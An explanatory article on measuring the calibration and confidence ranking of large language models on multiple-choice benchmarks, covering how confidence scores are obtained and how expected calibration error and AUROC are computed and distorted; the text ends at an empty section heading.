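# Calibration and selective classification for large language models: measuring ECE and AUROC on multiple-choice benchmarks

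## Multiple-choice tests, answers and confidence scores

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and builds its reply from these probabilities. Researchers commonly test such models with multiple-choice questions and report the share answered correctly. Each answer can also carry a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The reliability of these scores is separate from accuracy, and most research on it uses two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the scores with how often the model is right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how often right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. This ranking matters most when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

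### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lets researchers give different models the same test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 questions from freely available sources, such as practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. Hendrycks and colleagues set some aside as worked examples and for tuning, and counted 14,079 test questions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives 14,042, a difference too small to matter for averages.

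ARC-Challenge draws on school science for children of roughly 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 exam questions and ran two simple programs on them. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other picked the option whose words most often occur near the words of the question. The 2,590 questions that both programs answered incorrectly became the Challenge set. A typical question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but the word-association program gets it wrong because "mineral" and "hardness" occur together so often.

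By 2024 the leading models all scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *MMLU-Pro*. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight smaller models answered correctly, added problems from science websites and college-level collections, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options until each question had ten. Reviewers then removed the extra options that turned out to be correct, so only 83% of the questions still have ten. MMLU-Pro remains a standard choice for work on confidence. For example, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all 12,032 of its questions.

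GPQA Diamond is much smaller and much harder. Its questions were written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and it is the smallest of three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a question got into Diamond only if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts did not. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average, but answered only 34% of the 448-question set correctly.

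| Benchmark | Test questions | Options per question | Accuracy of blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 3 to 5 (average 4.0) | about 25% |
| MMLU | 14,042 or 14,079 | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 (average 9.47) | about 11% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% |

Smaller benchmarks give less precise estimates of accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error (the typical deviation due to which questions happen to be on the test) is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and about 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. Measures that split the answers into groups are even less precise, since ten groups of Diamond answers hold only about twenty each.

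### The correctness label

ECE and AUROC both need a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer. The label is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. When each question has one correct option, a program can produce the label by comparing two letters. Free-text answers take more work to grade, as Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) show in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, where they graded both formats. For a number, they rounded the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gave. For a formula, they used algebra software to simplify the expression and test whether it was equivalent to the reference. They could not grade some questions in free text at all, such as those that ask for a legal conclusion together with the reason for it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because generated text is hard to evaluate and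 has no standard metric.

Scoring a multiple-choice test requires a rule for deciding which letter counts as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability. This does not work directly for a model that writes out its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues therefore search the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", try a second pattern if that fails, and pick an option at random if that fails too. A random pick is labelled correct about one time in ten, and its correctness cannot be predicted from any confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead excludes replies that do not follow the expected format. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out replies that a real user would still have received.

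Errors in the answer key also make some labels wrong. When experts reviewed the material for MMLU-Pro, they found 350 questions from MMLU with an incorrect answer in the key. A model that answers such a question correctly gets a 0, and if its confidence was high, it wrongly appears overconfident. Finally, the label records only whether the answer matches the key, so a lucky guess among four options counts as much as knowledge.

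### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the average of the correctness labels, so it treats all errors alike. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-3, asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46; 23 is the number of pairs. This mistake lowers accuracy as much as one made with 30% confidence, although a person who saw the scores would probably have double-checked only the less confident answer.

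Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if the confidence of one tracks its correctness, because that model's low confidence signals likely errors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Model A attaches a score of 0.90 to every answer. Model B attaches 0.98 to 900 answers, of which 882 are right, and 0.18 to the other 100, of which 18 are right. A reviewer with time to check 100 answers will find 82 of model B's 100 errors by checking those with low scores. With model A, the reviewer can only check at random and should expect to find about ten.

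Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right, so in a calibrated model 80% of the answers given 0.8 are correct. Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only model B has discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their absolute values. A perfectly calibrated model can fail to flag any errors, as does one described by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. They attribute the flagging of errors to calibration, which therefore cannot be quite right.

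A model can also have good discrimination without being calibrated. Suppose model C gets 900 of the same 1,000 questions right, and assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.96 to every wrong one. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a reviewer who knew to set a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error. But a user who reads the scores as probabilities of being right would accept the answers scored 0.96, all of which are wrong.

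Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on what the scores are for. Someone who weighs the harm of a mistake against the benefit of acting on a single answer needs answers scored 0.9 to be correct about 90% of the time, while someone sorting answers for review needs only their order. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found that accurate models did not always give reliable scores. GPT-4.1 was among the more accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but gave more reliable scores. They also found that well-calibrated models were not necessarily good at ranking wrong answers below correct ones.

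### Where the two ideas come from

The study of calibration began with weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed that the US Weather Bureau score its forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2, because Brier adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain". The version now usual for right-or-wrong answers counts only one of these errors, so its scores are half as large. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have matched the frequency of rain exactly but scored a much worse 0.42, because it would not have distinguished one occasion from another. Brier also sorted 85 forecasts into five classes by stated probability and compared each class with the observed frequency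 of rain. Even in the class from 0.80 to 1.00, it rained in no more than half of the cases. He warned that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies would not by itself make forecasts useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster uses the extreme classes. Meteorologists later distinguished two tasks, sorting occasions by how likely rain is and assigning a probability to each group, which correspond closely to discrimination and calibration.

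The idea of declining to answer comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognition as a decision with a preassigned weight for each consequence, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. In 1970 he published a general relation between the two rates. *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, by Dalitz, credits Chow with introducing the reject option. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, later compared two ways for such a neural network to reject characters.

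In an early test of language models, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each MMLU subject and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) then measured both calibration and selective classification in 30 models. It reported ECE, citing work from Murphy (1973) to Guo and colleagues (2017), and separately reported accuracy on the questions each model was most confident about. Developers have been slower to adopt these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figure in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and note that OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included one.

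### Ten answers

A table as short as Brier's can show both properties in a single model. The one here uses invented numbers and lists ten multiple-choice questions in order of the model's confidence in its answers.

| Answer | Confidence score | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 (right) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 (right) |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 (right) |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 (wrong) |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1 (right) |
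| 6 | 0.75 | 1 (right) |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 (wrong) |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1 (right) |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 (wrong) |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 (wrong) |

Six answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60. The scores add up to 7.50, so mean confidence is 0.75, and the model is overconfident by 0.15 on average. The scores still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.84 for the right answers and 0.61 for the wrong ones. The ranking is good but imperfect. Answer 7 is wrong but ranks above answer 8, which is right. Answer 4 is a bigger problem because it is wrong but has the same score as answer 3 and a higher score than three of the right answers. A reviewer who checked every answer scored below 0.80 would catch three of the four errors but miss answer 4.

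## How a confidence score is obtained from a language model

Researchers take a language model's confidence score either from the probabilities the model computes or from the text it writes. This choice determines what the score means and how meaningful ECE is for it.

### From logits to the answer-letter probability

Before each new token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely token, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum over the vocabulary:

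P(token) = exp(logit of the token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a prompt contains the ARC-Challenge question about the visible property of a mineral, lists four options and ends with "Answer:". The logits in this table are invented.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Probability renormalised over the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (luster) | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
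| B (mass) | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| C (weight) | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| D (hardness) | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| All other tokens together | | 76.8 | 0.25 | |
| Sum | | 307.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The letter A has the highest probability, so it counts as the answer, and its probability is the answer-letter probability. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) calls this the maximum softmax probability and calculates it over the whole vocabulary, which here gives 0.48. Other researchers renormalise, which means they keep only the option letters and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The four letters' probabilities add up to 0.75, so A's rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.75 = 0.64. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2025) and *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto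 et al., 2026) use this version.

Renormalising never changes which letter has the highest probability, but it can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence. Suppose that on a second question the top letter has a probability of 0.55 and the four letters together have 0.95. This question gets a higher confidence than the mineral question when probabilities are taken over the whole vocabulary (0.55 against 0.48), but a lower one after renormalising (0.58 against 0.64). Renormalising can therefore affect AUROC as well as ECE.

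The probability assigned to tokens other than the answer letters often reflects uncertainty about how to begin the reply rather than about the answer, which is a good reason to renormalise over the letters. But renormalising can also hide a badly designed prompt, because the letters' probabilities then sum to 1 even if they originally totalled only 0.01. Recording the original total is an easy way to check for this. After renormalising, the top letter of four can never score below 0.25.

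Either version is the probability that the model's next token is A (in the renormalised version, given that it is one of the four letters). ECE measures how well this number also works as the probability that A is correct, which the softmax function does not guarantee. Plaut and colleagues also tried the highest logit as a score. ECE does not apply to logits because they are not probabilities, but AUROC does because it depends only on the order of the scores.

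Computing the answer-letter probability takes only one pass through the model, but it requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these, but commercial providers often withhold them. Tao and colleagues have no probability-based results for Anthropic's Claude models or for OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* switched reasoning off to request token probabilities but still got an empty list when the request also specified a structured output format. Another user, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini.

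### The space before the letter

The space between "Answer:" and the letter affects the score. Many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, merge a space with the letter that follows it. Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" (number 35 in its vocabulary) and another for a space followed by "D" (number 423). In some published work, the prompt ends with the space and the score is the probability of the bare letter, which is the same token that appears in the list of options. In other work, the prompt ends at the colon and the score is the probability of the space and letter together, which is the token the tokeniser produces when it processes the full text "Answer: D".

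*Mind the Gap* compared the two methods on MMLU with 15 open-weight models. The combined token gave higher accuracy for every model, significantly so for all but two. Using it also changed the top-ranked model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9% and ECE fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points. ECE improved for 12 of the 15 models, but for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct it rose from 3.9 to 4.9 points.

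The combined token probably works better because it mostly filled this position in the training data, where a prompt ending in a separate space would be unusual. When the researchers labelled the options with numbers, the two methods gave identical results, because Llama's tokeniser always separates a space from a digit. The combined token is the better default, but these differences are large enough that ECE figures from two papers are hard to compare unless both report exactly how the prompt ended.

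### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the first token after the prompt suited earlier models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models like GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their continuations were hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the answer options instead. Chat models may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the letter with the highest first-token probability may differ from the one the model eventually writes.

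Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option with the highest first-token probability differs from the one the model chooses in its written reply. They told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, and used a classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The two choices differed in 9.0% of cases for Mixtral 8x7B and in 51.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and larger models had fewer mismatches. That Llama model scored 41.0% on its written answers but 34.9% on its first tokens. It also refused in writing to answer any question in the "moral scenarios" subject, although its first-token probabilities still produced a letter for each one. All six models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the problem can arise with any model that does not start its reply with a letter.

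An example in the prompt can distort the first token too. Wang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a set of survey questions with a format example that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token method then selected C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only asked for a reply starting with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

Such a mismatch invalidates the score because the confidence belongs to one letter and the correctness label to another. To avoid it, Plaut and colleagues let the model write its reply, then search the reply for the first letter followed by a period. If they find none, they look for a letter alone or the text of an option. They use the token they find for both the label and the confidence score. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, instead ask the model to end its reply with the answer in a fixed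 format, which makes the letter easy to locate.

### Signals other than the letter

Researchers who cannot read the letter's probability, or who want a score that covers more than one token, have several alternatives.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer itself | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-letter probability | Token probabilities | None | Probability that the model writes the chosen letter next |
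| Length-normalised probability | Probabilities of all tokens in the response | None | Average probability per token |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short extra prompt | Probability that the model calls its answer true |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | The model's own estimate, in writing |
| Hedging score | Text only | One call to a second model | The second model's estimate of how sure the text sounds |
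| Agreement among samples | Text only | Often ten more responses | Share of samples with the same answer |

All of these numbers lie between 0 and 1, so ECE can be computed from any of them, but a poor result means different things for different signals.

The length-normalised probability covers the whole response. Multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens gives the probability of the exact text, but this shrinks with every added token, so long responses would always look uncertain. Tao and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiate the result, which gives the geometric mean:

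score = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n]

The geometric mean of a response's token probabilities is not the probability of any event, and in a long response the answer barely affects it. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, 49 of them with a probability of 0.98 and the answer letter with 0.50. The score is 0.967. If the letter had a probability of 0.95 instead, the score would be 0.979. ECE computed from this score therefore mostly compares accuracy with how predictable the wording was.

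A variant applies the same averaging to the text of each option. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) computes the length-normalised probability of every option given the question and the reasoning so far, so that short options do not score higher merely because they have fewer tokens. It repeats this after each sentence of reasoning, which shows how the option probabilities change.

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether the answer is right. The prompt in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) offers two choices, (A) True and (B) False, and the score is the probability of "True". Among the signals taken from token probabilities, this one fits ECE most naturally, because the model is asked whether its answer is right, which is what the correctness label records. But the score is still a token probability, so it too depends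 on the prompt's spacing and on whether it is renormalised. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

The hedging score relies on expressions such as "probably" and "I think". Tao and colleagues instructed each model to convey any doubt in its wording. They then removed any explicit confidence figure from the reply and had a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate the rest from 0 to 1. In the rating instructions' examples, an answer that begins with "I think" gets 0.8, one that names two possibilities gets 0.5, and one that avoids the question gets 0.

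To check the judge, they had it rate sentences saying that someone believes an everyday statement is, for example, "almost certain" or "highly unlikely". The ratings rose with the confidence the phrase expressed. This supports using the score to rank answers, but it does not show that a phrase rated 0.8 should correspond to being right 80% of the time. A high ECE could therefore come from the model's choice of words or from how the judge converts them into numbers.

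One way to measure confidence is to have the model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and check how often the answers agree. Tao and colleagues drew ten extra responses and used the share that agreed with the original answer as the confidence score. In a second version, they replaced the original answer with the most common one in the sample and used its share instead. This also changed the correctness labels. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B rose from 69.7% to 72.3%, so the two versions' confidence scores apply to different sets of answers.

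The share of samples that give the same answer estimates the probability that the model will give that answer again. A model that makes the same mistake every time will therefore still score 1. With ten samples, the score can take only eleven values. When a model replies with a single letter sampled from its unmodified probabilities, the share converges on that letter's probability, so sampling can approximate the probability when the provider hides it. When the model reasons before answering, the share and the letter's probability measure different things.

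### Stated confidence and round numbers

Stated confidence is the simplest signal to obtain from a commercial model, since the user only has to ask for a number. Tao and colleagues request a short step-by-step explanation, then the option letter, then a confidence from 0 to 100. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* asks for a guess and a probability from 0 to 1, with no explanation. ECE is a fair check on the reply because the model is asked how likely its answer is to be correct. But the model generates the number as it does any other text, and some numbers are much more common in text than others.

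*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collected stated confidence from six models on 1,000 MMLU questions, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and 1,319 mathematics problems. The scale offered 101 values, but each model used only 15 to 28 of them. The three most common values accounted for 78.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 92.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of a model's responses.

| Model | Most common value | Share of responses | Top three values together | Distinct values used |
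|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |

The models were wrong too often to justify their high scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on only 79% of the answers for which it reported 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those for which it reported 95. Dai and Wang conclude that the most common value works as a default output. The scores still carry some information, since all six models more often gave the higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one. But because most answers share a few values, many ECE bins are sparse or empty, and ties are common when computing AUROC.

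The choice of scale also matters. Dai and Wang repeated the test with scales from 0–5 to 0–100 and scored the results with a measure from psychology that captures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty. Every model did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, though the gains were modest, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The 0–5 scale was too coarse and gave the worst separation for every model. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' ratings stayed close to 100 instead of spreading over the new range. This is further evidence that the ratings partly reflect habit, and that "stated confidence" is a single measurement only when the scale is fixed.

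### What reasoning does to the letter's probability

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning reaches a conclusion that clearly supports option A, the model is almost certain to answer A. The probability of the letter A then mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to A, and reflects little of the uncertainty about whether that reasoning is correct.

Suppose a model reasons through the same question ten times and answers B six times and C four times, and that after each piece of reasoning the chosen letter has a probability of 0.99. Any single response then gives a confidence of 0.99, even though the model chooses B only about 60% of the time. Agreement among samples captures this uncertainty because it covers many lines of reasoning, whereas the letter's probability is conditional on only one.

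Fu and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from seven models on MMLU. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE got worse for five of the seven, rising from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It improved for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy also rose. But on the questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, ECE got worse for all seven, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Looking only at these questions removes the effect of changed answers.

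Ozaki and colleagues found the same overconfidence in all nine models they tested. They appended "So, the answer is" to each model's reasoning and read the renormalised probabilities of the answer options. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 63% of the time with an ECE of 0.33, which puts its average confidence at about 0.96. Its AUROC was 0.502, barely better than random ordering. Several others also scored close to 0.5, although Llama 3.3 reached 0.733.

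The letter's probability can remain useful after reasoning. Fu and colleagues describe a wrong answer, reached by coherent but mistaken reasoning, whose letter had a probability of 94%, while letters that followed correct reasoning typically had over 99%. They also describe a correct answer whose probability rose by about 10 percentage points after reasoning that contributed nothing useful. Two examples are too few to show how common either case is, but they suggest that any remaining signal lies in small differences near 100%, where ten equal-width bins would put 94% and 99% in the same bin.

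### Confidence before and after reasoning

A prompt can ask the model to state its confidence before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are estimates of different quantities. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question. Afterwards it can also use its reasoning and answer, so its confidence should estimate whether that particular answer is right.

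Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right six times. The ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.75 on every attempt. After reasoning, it is 1 on the six right attempts and 0 on the two wrong ones. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates the right attempts from the wrong ones. The first can still separate easy questions from hard ones, so it is useful for deciding whether a question is worth a long attempt.

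Finlay and colleagues trained two models, each to give two confidence estimates. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the share of successful attempts at the question and the second for matching whether the individual answer was correct. On a mathematics benchmark, the smaller model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best single-estimate method. Most evaluations of existing models use only one estimate, and which one depends on the prompt. Tao and colleagues ask the model for its confidence after it has given an explanation and an answer. A prompt that requests only a guess and a probability gets something between the two kinds of estimate, because the model has an answer to assess but no written reasoning.

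### Replies without a readable answer

Some replies contain no answer that a program can extract. Tao and colleagues list the usual causes: the model implies an answer without naming a letter, breaks the required format, returns nothing, or runs out of tokens while still reasoning. They exclude these replies, along with any that lack a readable confidence score. This removes 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 questions for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its series. Plaut and colleagues keep unreadable replies, label them wrong and give them a confidence of 0, reasoning that a reply without an answer has not answered the question correctly.

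These two rules can produce very different results from the same replies. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 600 are right, 300 are wrong and 100 are unreadable. On the 900 readable replies, ECE is 0.12 and AUROC is 0.70.

| Treatment of the 100 unreadable replies | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.667 | 0.120 | 0.700 |
| Count them wrong with confidence 0 | 0.600 | 0.108 | 0.775 |

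Under the second rule, each unreadable reply has a confidence of 0 and a label of 0, so it adds no error and lowers the average error (provided no readable answer falls in the lowest bin). AUROC rises because the 100 unreadable replies are added to the 300 wrong answers and rank below every right answer: (300 × 0.70 + 100 × 1) ÷ 400 = 0.775. The model appears better on both measures because it failed to follow the format. This probably had little effect in the tests by Plaut and colleagues, since most models nearly always answered in the right format and only weak ones like Falcon 7B had difficulty.

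Dropping unreadable replies raises accuracy and limits the results to questions on which the model followed instructions, so two models may be compared on different sets of questions. Reporting the share of unreadable replies alongside the metrics lets readers judge how much the treatment of these replies affects the results.

A similar effect explains why the smallest models had some of the highest AUROCs under the hedging scores of Tao and colleagues, even though larger models generally gave more reliable scores. Qwen3-0.6B answered only 25% of the questions correctly, yet its hedging scores had an AUROC of 0.763, against 0.705 for Qwen3-32B. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of just 0.526. The researchers found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of certainty. The judge tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong.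 The high AUROC therefore came from the judge's low ratings of badly formed replies, not from the small model's ability to signal when it was guessing. Dropping unreadable replies evidently did not prevent this, perhaps because a reply can contain a readable letter and number and still break the instructions.

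## Expected calibration error: how it is computed and what distorts it

ECE summarizes in one number how closely a model's confidence scores match its accuracy, given a score and a correctness label for each answer. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), a paper on recalibration, which means adjusting scores after training, is usually cited for ECE. Interest in ECE grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that neural networks were becoming worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors. ECE can be computed in a few lines of code, but its value depends on how the researcher groups the answers, and on a small benchmark much of it can be noise.

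### The true error and its estimate

Suppose a researcher could put unlimited questions of the same kind to a model. For each confidence value c, the researcher would find the share of answers scored c that are right, and take its distance from c. The average of these distances over all answers is the true calibration error:

true calibration error = average over answers of |P(right, given confidence c) − c|

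Many papers also call this quantity ECE. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) uses separate names for the ECE computed from test data and the true calibration error, because the computed value can be higher or lower than the true one.

A finite test gives no direct access to the true error. Answer-letter probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so the share of right answers among those scored 0.8137 would usually rest on a single answer. The researcher therefore sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares averages:

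ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The ten invented answers from the first section show how this works. Five equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into steps of 0.2.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | none | | | | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
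| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1 to 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Sum | | | | | 1.50 |

Dividing 1.50 by the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.15.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. All four points for the ten answers lie below the diagonal. ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

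Some researchers place each point at the centre of its bin instead. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises against this because scores often cluster at one end of a bin. If a language model gives a confidence of 0.99 to every answer in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 and gets 99% of them right, plotting the point at the bin's centre, 0.95, would make the model look underconfident.

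Lane also draws error bars that show the standard error of each accuracy. For the bin with three answers in the table, the standard error is about 0.27, so its gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The points do not show how many answers are in each bin, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) plots the distribution of the scores above each diagram. On a benchmark where 90% of the answers score above 0.9, a large dip at 0.4 may add almost nothing to ECE.

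### Bin edges

With ten bins instead of five, several of the scores fall exactly on an edge. A score of 0.90 belongs to the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 if bins are closed on the right (include their upper edge), and to the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 if they are closed on the left (include their lower edge). Each entry in this table lists the answers in the bin, followed by the gap times the number of answers.

| Bin | Closed on the right | Closed on the left |
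|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10: 0.35 | 10: 0.35 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 9: 0.50 | none |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | none | 9: 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 7, 8: 0.35 | 8: 0.35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 6: 0.25 | 6, 7: 0.45 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3, 4, 5: 0.65 | 5: 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1, 2: 0.10 | 1, 2, 3, 4: 0.70 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The same answers thus have an ECE of 0.15, 0.22 or 0.25. Published papers use both conventions. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* uses 15 bins closed on the right, following Guo and colleagues. *MedML*, a paper on predicting hospital admissions, uses ten bins closed on the left.

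Whether a bin includes its upper or lower edge matters a great deal for stated confidence, because models tend to give round numbers, but hardly matters for answer-letter probabilities, which almost never fall on an edge. For example, it determines which bin holds the many answers to which the Llama 4 models gave a confidence of 90 in Dai and Wang's tests. A program also needs an exception at one end of the scale. If every bin excludes its upper edge, a stated confidence of 100 belongs to no bin.

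### When ECE only measures overconfidence

With five bins, the ECE of 0.15 equals overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, 0.75 − 0.60. This happens whenever every bin is overconfident. The gaps between confidence and accuracy then all have the same sign, so their weighted average equals the overall gap, regardless of the number of bins.

With ten bins closed on the right, the bin with answers 1 and 2 and the bin with answer 6 are underconfident. They contribute −0.10 and −0.25 to mean confidence minus accuracy, but ECE uses absolute values, so it counts them as +0.10 and +0.25. This raises the sum by twice 0.35, from 1.50 to 2.20.

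ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which provides a useful check on published figures. When a model gives nearly every letter it chooses a probability close to 1, as the distilled Qwen model did after reasoning, its ECE is close to its error rate. Mean confidence and accuracy then provide almost all the information that ECE does, and also show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

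### Other ways to group and average

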